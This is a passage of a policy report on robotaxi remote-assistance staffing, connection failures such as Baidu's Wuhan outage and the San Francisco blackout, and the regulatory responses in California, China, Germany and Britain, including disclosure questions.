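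Designers have to decide how long a vehicle should wait before it treats the connection as lost. A car may lose its signal for a minute in a tunnel, and if it stopped after 30 seconds, it would block the tunnel. But the longer it waits, the further it drives with nobody able to advise it, talk to its passengers or order it off the road. None of the seven companies that replied to Markey gave its time limit.

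In 2023, Cruise's cars each requested help about once every 16 to 20 minutes, which gives a rough idea of the risk of driving on without a connection. A car that needed two minutes to reach a parking place would have about a one in ten chance of needing help on the way, so around ten out of 100 cars would get stuck, compared with all 100 if they stopped where they were. If the nearest safe place was the next exit of an elevated road, five minutes away, about a quarter would get stuck. The real numbers would probably be lower, since Cruise's cars also requested help as a precaution. Letting cars drive on to a safe place therefore looks much better than stopping them immediately, as long as the fault has not affected their ability to drive.

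### The safeguards companies describe

The companies' replies to Markey describe two main safeguards. Most of the companies have more than one control room, and most say their vehicles can reach a safe state without a remote connection.

Waymo has four centres on two continents. If one has an outage, software automatically transfers its work to the others, and the company can call in more assistants. Zoox can also transfer sessions between its centres, for example during a fire drill. Aurora has sites in Texas and Pennsylvania, and Tesla's staff in Palo Alto serve as a backup for those in Austin. Motional has a single centre in Las Vegas, and all of May Mobility's assistants work in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

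A second centre is only useful if it has enough people to take over. Suppose Waymo's 70 assistants were spread equally over its four centres and ordinary requests kept 55 of them busy. Losing one centre would leave about 52, slightly too few to keep up, and a queue would grow until more people logged in. Losing a centre in the United States would do more harm to the response to collisions, because the whole Event Response Team works in that country. A company that cuts its staffing ratio to the minimum therefore weakens its backup centres, even if it keeps every centre open.

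None of this would have helped Cruise in June 2022 or, probably, Baidu in 2026. If vehicles can't reach the servers that assign their requests, they can't reach any control room, so a single failure can still cut off four centres that share those servers. Nuro wrote that it has several backups for the connection itself, which is closer to what Cruise and Baidu needed, but it gave no details.

The companies' plans for a lost connection also differ. Waymo lets its vehicles drive on to a suitable stopping place and tells its assistants to report serious delays in the connection. Zoox wrote that its robotaxis can operate fully without a connection and can pull over by themselves. Nuro's vehicles "come to a safe state", which could mean stopping in a parking space or in the road.

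Motional wrote that if the connection fails while an assistant is helping, the vehicle moves to a safe position or stays in one. It also wrote that it brings vehicles to a safe state whenever they lose their connection, partly so that staff can keep track of the fleet. A vehicle might therefore stop even though it can still drive and doesn't need help. This is sensible when one vehicle has a broken modem, but a server failure could make every vehicle in the fleet stop at about the same time.

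Wuhan shows why it matters where a car stops. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside, but many evidently didn't. Lu's car eventually left the carriageway, so it had somewhere to go. Either its software couldn't drive there earlier, or Baidu had programmed it to wait for permission.

Waymo's promise is more reassuring than what happened in Wuhan, but the San Francisco blackout did not test it, since most of the cars there apparently kept their connection. Pulling over is also harder for a whole fleet than for one car, because hundreds of vehicles would need kerb space at once, in streets where most of it may already be taken. A company could test this by disconnecting a large group of empty cars on a quiet night and counting how many stopped in a traffic lane.

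### The work after the cars have stopped

Once the cars have stopped, the company needs people to talk to passengers, tell police which cars are stuck and where, and drive out to fetch the cars that won't restart. Many of these people are not remote assistants.

The first task is to answer passengers. Suppose 60 of 100 stopped cars have passengers, all of them call at once, and each call lasts five minutes. The last caller waits 25 minutes for an answer if there are ten agents, and five minutes if there are 30. People who get no answer also call again, which adds to the queue. The passenger in Wuhan who called more than 20 times may have been in a queue like this, but a shortage of agents doesn't explain why the emergency button kept cutting off, which was presumably a technical fault.

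The right advice also depends on the car's surroundings. In Wuhan, one passenger saw an on-screen instruction to stay inside with the seat belt fastened, and then an agent told them to get out. Either instruction could be correct on a quiet street. On an elevated ring road, staying inside risks a collision from behind, and getting out means walking through fast traffic. Reuters reported that some passengers were afraid to open the doors and called the police instead. An agent who has lost the car's video can't judge which is safer, so police on the road may have to decide.

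Retrieving cars takes longest. If a crew needs half an hour for each car, including the drive, ten crews would clear 100 cars in five hours and 25 crews would clear them in two. Few companies would have 25 crews on standby. At Pony.ai's figure of three people per 100 robotaxis for daily operations, whichever jobs that covers, each person would have about 33 stopped cars to handle.

Cars may also need remote assistants when the connection returns, because someone has to check each one before it moves off. A ratio of one assistant to 20 cars would provide five assistants for a fleet of 100. If each check takes two minutes, they would need 40 minutes to check the whole fleet. China's minimum of one to three would provide 34 assistants, who could finish in six minutes. Low staffing can therefore prolong this kind of failure, though it doesn't cause it.

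### China's inspections and the pause in permits

Apollo Go stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan on 1 April. On 14 April, officials from the ministries responsible for industry, public security and transport met to discuss driverless vehicles. They ordered local authorities across the country to inspect their test programmes, correct any problems and improve their emergency response, according to *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (People's Government of Hunan Province, 2026). The announcement mentions "recent safety events" but does not name Baidu.

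In late April, Bloomberg cited unnamed people who said that China had stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, a stronger measure that the government never publicly announced. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new tests or expand to another city, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), which carried the Bloomberg story. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Existing services could continue, and both Pony.ai and WeRide said that theirs were running normally.

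The ban on adding vehicles seems to have been looser than Bloomberg described. Pony.ai had more than 1,700 vehicles by 24 May, about 250 more than two months earlier, according to Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026). WeRide's Chinese fleet grew by about 200 between late March and the end of April. Some of the added vehicles may already have had permits, or the companies may have counted cars not yet carrying passengers. WeRide's chief executive, Tony Han, argued against restricting the whole industry and wanted safety rules modelled on aviation.

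Regulators finished their review in late June and began issuing permits again in some cities, Bloomberg reported in July. One of the first went to Momenta, a Chinese driving software company, which announced on 21 July that it could test robotaxis in Shenzhen, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026). *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reports that the new permits covered only testing at first, not commercial service without a safety driver, and that each city had to do its own safety assessment before allowing more tests.

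By October, the carmaker Xpeng had received a licence to carry paying passengers in its robotaxis in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026). The licence is for "demonstration operations", a last stage before full commercial approval. The pause on new permits had therefore ended in at least some cities, though no national announcement set out the terms.

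Baidu's return to Wuhan has been slower. Residents saw its cars on the streets again from early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August, people could book rides in three districts. Consumer Daily described these as mostly suburban areas with simpler traffic, and found that users in one of them, Caidian, waited a long time without getting a car. The August rides were evidently not a full restart, since city officials said in November that Apollo Go was running road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return of its commercial pilot service, according to Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

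Baidu's Apollo Go also updated the risk notice in its booking app on 18 August, Consumer Daily reported. It lists network faults, lost communication, hacking and power failures as known risks, which passengers accept by ordering a ride. The notice does not make a car that loses its connection stop in a safer place.

In August 2026 China published mandatory safety requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems, which take effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). According to the commentary on iFeng, the June draft would require the vehicle's own system to control the vehicle in a reasonable way when the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails, rather than leave the problem to a remote assistant. If the final standard keeps that provision, manufacturers will have to show that their cars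 can cope without a connection. The standard would still have to specify whether stopping in the lane of an elevated road counts as reasonable.

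## Rules on staffing, response times and disclosure

Since 1 July 2026, robotaxi companies in California have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. The state sets no minimum number of remote assistants and no deadline for clearing a stuck car from the road. China's transport ministry set a minimum of one remote officer for every three taxis.

A regulator who wants control rooms to cope with a surge in requests for help can set a staffing ratio, require a result such as a maximum response time, or make companies disclose how they operate. A company could comply with many versions of these rules and still leave most of its fleet stuck during a blackout.

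### Ratios, results and disclosure

A minimum ratio controls how many people a company has on duty, and an inspector can check it by counting. Whether those people can handle a surge depends on how strict the ratio is. In the earlier model of a blackout, 1,000 vehicles needed about 175 assistants. A minimum of one assistant per three vehicles would provide 333, but one per 20 would provide only 50, enough to keep about 283 vehicles moving.

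A ratio of about one assistant to six vehicles would be just enough. At $40 an hour for each assistant, it would cost about $7 per vehicle-hour, compared with 93 cents at Waymo's ratio of one to 43. A company would have to pay this even if its cars crossed dark junctions without asking for help.

A rule that requires a result, such as a response time, lets the company decide how many people it needs, but its effect depends heavily on how the regulator measures that result. Suppose a company must answer 99% of requests within ten seconds, averaged over three months. In ordinary traffic, the model's 1,000 vehicles would send about 6.5 million requests in that time, and very few would wait ten seconds. A five-hour blackout would add about 25,000 late answers, each after a wait of around nine minutes. That is 0.4% of the total, so the company would still meet its target. If the target applied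 to each hour separately, the company would miss it during the blackout.

An assistant could also meet a ten-second response limit by telling the car to keep waiting, which would leave it where it is. A limit on clearance time, from when a car blocks a lane until the lane is free, is harder to evade because it also includes the time taken by the car's software and retrieval crews. But clearance partly depends on traffic, which the company doesn't control, and a tight limit could encourage assistants to hurry cars through junctions.

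Disclosure rules don't require any particular level of staffing. They work only if a city, an investor or a regulator acts on the figures, and a company can publish an accurate average ratio while having no staff in reserve.

### California's deadlines for emergencies

California's deadlines come from Assembly Bill 1777, which became law on 27 September 2024, according to Plural Policy's *AB 1777* (2024). The legislature passed it after San Francisco public safety officials complained about robotaxis. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless vehicles may use public roads, adopted detailed rules on 28 April 2026. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

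The table gives the time limits in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers commercial services. The first four limits apply to driverless vehicles weighing less than 10,001 pounds when loaded, which include robotaxis.

| What the company must do | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Answer its emergency phone line | 30 seconds |
| Respond to an official using the car's voice link | 30 seconds |
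| Direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area after an official's message | Two minutes |
| Give officials what they need to start sending such messages | 30 business days |
| Pass a police notice of a traffic violation to the DMV | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority |

The phone rule addresses one of the clearest failures of the San Francisco blackout, when a city dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo's hotline. It should be cheap to follow. Dispatchers made 31 calls in about five hours. If each had taken five minutes to handle, the calls would have kept one worker busy about half the time. With three workers answering, fewer than 2% of calls would have had to wait, though waits would have been more common if calls came in clusters. At the earlier estimate of $350,000 a year per desk, three desks would cost about $1 million a year.

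Those three people could answer every call on time while hundreds of cars waited for an assistant. The people who answer must have "situational awareness" of the car, and the company must have remote staff who can immobilise it, move it as an official directs or let the official move it. But the rules set no deadline for these actions. They also allow customer support workers to answer the line, since the DMV's definition of remote operations support includes them.

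The two-minute limit covers only the company's order to its fleet. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that cars already in the area must leave and others must not enter, but the rules set no deadline for leaving. Violations can lead to restrictions on the company's permit. A company could send the order within seconds, but a car waiting for advice at a dark junction might be unable to obey until an assistant answered. An order covering a large area could lengthen the queue for assistance if many cars needed help to turn round.

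Most of these provisions would fail if a car lost its connection, because remote staff could neither see the car nor move it. The DMV requires companies to use a redundant communications network and to describe what their vehicles do if the link fails. A second mobile network would not help if the fault lay in the company's servers, as it probably did in Wuhan. Firefighters might then need an override to move the car themselves. The DMV requires companies to give firefighters access to an override if a car has one, but does not require every car to have one.

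Police can also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that these notices carry no specified penalty and that it is unclear what the DMV will do with them.

### How California oversees the control room

California's rules on remote staff apply to both test vehicles and commercial services. Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must describe how it assigns requests and its method for deciding how many assistants must be available at a given time. The company chooses that method, so it could use the square-root formula for ordinary traffic, describe it accurately and make no allowance for a blackout. The DMV could object when it reviews a permit application, but the rules set no numerical standard.

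The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles don't pose an unreasonable risk. It must cover response times for remote assistance and the average and maximum transmission delays. Companies can mark parts of their submissions as confidential business information if they justify it, and the public can then request only the redacted version. The DMV may therefore know much more about waiting times than the public does.

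Every assistant needs training and certification for each type of request they handle, so a company that wants reserve staff for surges has to train them in advance. Assistants must hold a valid driving licence, but it can be a foreign one, as the DMV confirmed to the California State Assembly. Waymo can therefore keep using its centres in the Philippines. Remote drivers face stricter rules and need a DMV permit, three years with a valid licence and a nearly clean driving record.

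The new rules also require companies to report "immobilisations" every quarter. Previously, the DMV learned about stuck cars only from social media and the news. Each report must include how many minutes the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at once. The first full quarter after the rules were adopted was July to September 2026.

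These reports will omit most of the stops that a shortage of assistants causes. According to the California State Assembly, an immobilisation is a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, in person or remotely. A car that waits 20 minutes for advice and then drives off by itself doesn't count. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars eventually drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the 1,593 long stops. Under the new definition, Waymo would have had to report only about 60 of them, and perhaps fewer, because some of the cars it retrieved had parked out of the way.

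Data collected by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) fill part of this gap. They include the number of stops for remote assistance, though that number doesn't show how long the cars waited. The CPUC leaves on-road vehicle safety to the DMV, but it requires each company to have a Passenger Safety Plan and to submit a new version before any operational change that would materially affect it. Waymo did this in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) for the expansion that the CPUC approved in August. The new plan included a tool for arranging a replacement ride after an interrupted trip, which helps a stranded passenger but doesn't shorten the control room's response time. It is unclear whether reducing the number of assistants per car would count as a material change.

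California's most useful new power in a surge may be its ability to shrink a fleet. The California DMV can now limit how many cars a company runs in an area each day, shorten its hours, or require a person in each car. Previously the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars caused repeated disruption in August 2023, the agency had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut. In the blackout model, a smaller fleet with the same staff had fewer stuck cars and shorter waits. The DMV can impose a restriction immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, but it would probably struggle to act within the hour it took San Francisco's queue to become unmanageable, so the power is better suited to limiting a fleet before the next emergency.

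### Germany, Britain and international standards

German law allows one person to supervise several driverless vehicles and sets no maximum. A 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act requires each vehicle to have a technical supervisor, who can switch it off and approve manoeuvres it proposes but doesn't have to watch it continuously. The vehicle's keeper, usually the operating company, must ensure that someone carries out these duties. A public authority approves the area where the vehicle may operate. The keeper therefore decides first whether it has enough supervisors, and the authorities can question that decision.

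Germany also requires a vehicle to enter a minimal risk condition by itself if it loses its radio link. This protects against a car driving on unsupervised, but a server failure could stop an entire fleet at once. The law requires each vehicle to stop in the safest place it can, which would help only if enough safe places were nearby.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also sets no ratio. It provides for licensed operators who are responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys with nobody in charge inside the vehicle. One employee can therefore oversee several vehicles if the operator can still meet that responsibility, and the licensing authority must judge whether it can. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for passenger pilots earlier.

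A UN agency adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles in June 2026, with China's support, according to RTHK's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN vehicle regulations generally set conditions for approving a type of vehicle and leave daily operation to national law, so they are unlikely to limit how many vehicles each remote assistant serves.

China's mandatory standard, due to take effect on 1 July 2027, is also mainly about the vehicle. It requires manufacturers to test their driving systems in simulation, on test tracks and on roads, according to *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*. RTHK adds that the systems must be as safe as human drivers and have safe procedures for switching automated driving on and off. Neither account mentions a staffing ratio. The standard could still affect staffing if it keeps the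 draft's requirement that a car cope by itself when remote assistance fails, because cars that can clear the road without a response put less pressure on remote staff.

### Senator Markey's investigation

The United States had no federal standard for remote assistance when Senator Markey began his investigation. In letters dated 3 February 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked companies how often their vehicles start a remote session, per mile or per trip, and how often a human's input changes what the vehicle does. It also requested internal policies on staffing ratios and connection failures.

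All seven companies declined to disclose how often their vehicles get help, and Waymo also treated its staffing ratio as confidential.

Senator Edward J. Markey asked for the average and worst-case time between a vehicle's request and the moment a human begins to deal with it, including any time in a queue. This was one of the most useful questions, but it got little attention. The figures his office later compiled cover only transmission delay, which hardly changes when assistants are busy. Waymo described its average wait for an answer, but an average can hide long waits on a bad day that a worst-case figure would have shown.

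Markey accused the companies of a "stunning lack of transparency" and asked NHTSA to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. He also said he was working on legislation to regulate remote assistants. His letters call for all remote assistance to be based in the United States, which at the time only Florida required. Such a rule would address his concerns about security and foreign licences, but it wouldn't increase the number of assistants available during a blackout, and might reduce it if a company could not afford to replace all its foreign staff.

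### Whether companies should have to disclose

The companies have a reasonable case for keeping some figures secret. If competitors knew how often cars request help and how long each request takes, they could work out how good the software is and what the service costs to run. A breakdown by street or hour could also show where a company has the most customers. Waymo made essentially this argument when it withheld the number of stalls in the blackout.

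The trade secret argument is much weaker for totals. Waymo published the number of stalls three weeks after calling it a trade secret, and anyone can work out its staffing ratio from the totals it has released. Cruise told reporters its ratio, and Pony.ai gave investors one when the number was improving, so companies evidently don't always consider the ratio too valuable to share.

They could also object that the public would misread the numbers. Senator Edward J. Markey's letters are an unintended example. They cite an anonymous former Waymo operator who reportedly intervened about 30 times a day, while Waymo reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020, and they call the reason for the discrepancy unclear. The two figures most likely measure different things, because a car can receive advice without leaving automated mode. California has since stopped requiring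 disengagement reports.

A more serious risk is that publishing the number of requests would discourage companies from letting their cars request help. A car that requests help at every dark traffic signal would look worse than one that drives straight through. This is a good reason to publish waiting times, defined the same way for every company, instead of request counts, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing.

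The case for disclosure is strongest where a staffing shortage harms people who aren't customers. Unlike passengers, who can switch to another service, fire crews have to deal with whichever company's car is blocking the street. San Francisco's officials had to plan for the next emergency without knowing how many people would be available to move the cars. Confidential reports to the DMV are better than none, but they help a fire chief only if the DMV shares them or acts on them.

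### What an outsider would need to know

A staffing ratio alone is a poor guide to surge capacity. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 vehicles and 23 assistants, close to Waymo's ratio, and each request takes 30 seconds to handle. In a blackout, vehicles need help 15% of the time at the first company and 5% at the second. By the earlier formula, the first company can keep about 130 vehicles moving and the second about 437.

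The table lists the figures that would distinguish them, with what was public in late 2026.

| Figure | What it would show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants on duty by hour, and the requests each can take | How many people can answer ordinary requests | Waymo's worldwide total of about 70, from February |
| Vehicles on the road in each city at the busiest hour | How many could get stuck together | 829 Waymo cars in the blackout area over 11 hours |
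| Share of time each vehicle needed help in past emergencies | How much work a similar event would create | Nothing |
| Longest waits in the worst hour | Whether the control room has already been overwhelmed | Nothing |
| Trained staff who could start within an hour | How quickly capacity could grow | Nothing |
| Time taken to clear blocked lanes | How soon others could use the road | Nothing for cars that drive off by themselves |

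The longest waits are probably the best single figure to publish. They reflect staffing, software and how a company manages its queue, and they reveal little about where its customers are. But a company that has never faced a large emergency could report short waits and still be unprepared for one.

A drill could provide the missing evidence. On a quiet night, a regulator could have several hundred parked cars send realistic requests for an hour, without warning the control room, and record how long the cars waited and how many extra assistants logged in. It could then publish only the number of vehicles the control room can support in a blackout, much as a fire inspector posts a hall's maximum occupancy. In the earlier model, 41 assistants could support about 273 vehicles. The DMV can already limit a company's fleet if it finds that the number of vehicles on the road poses an unreasonable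 risk.
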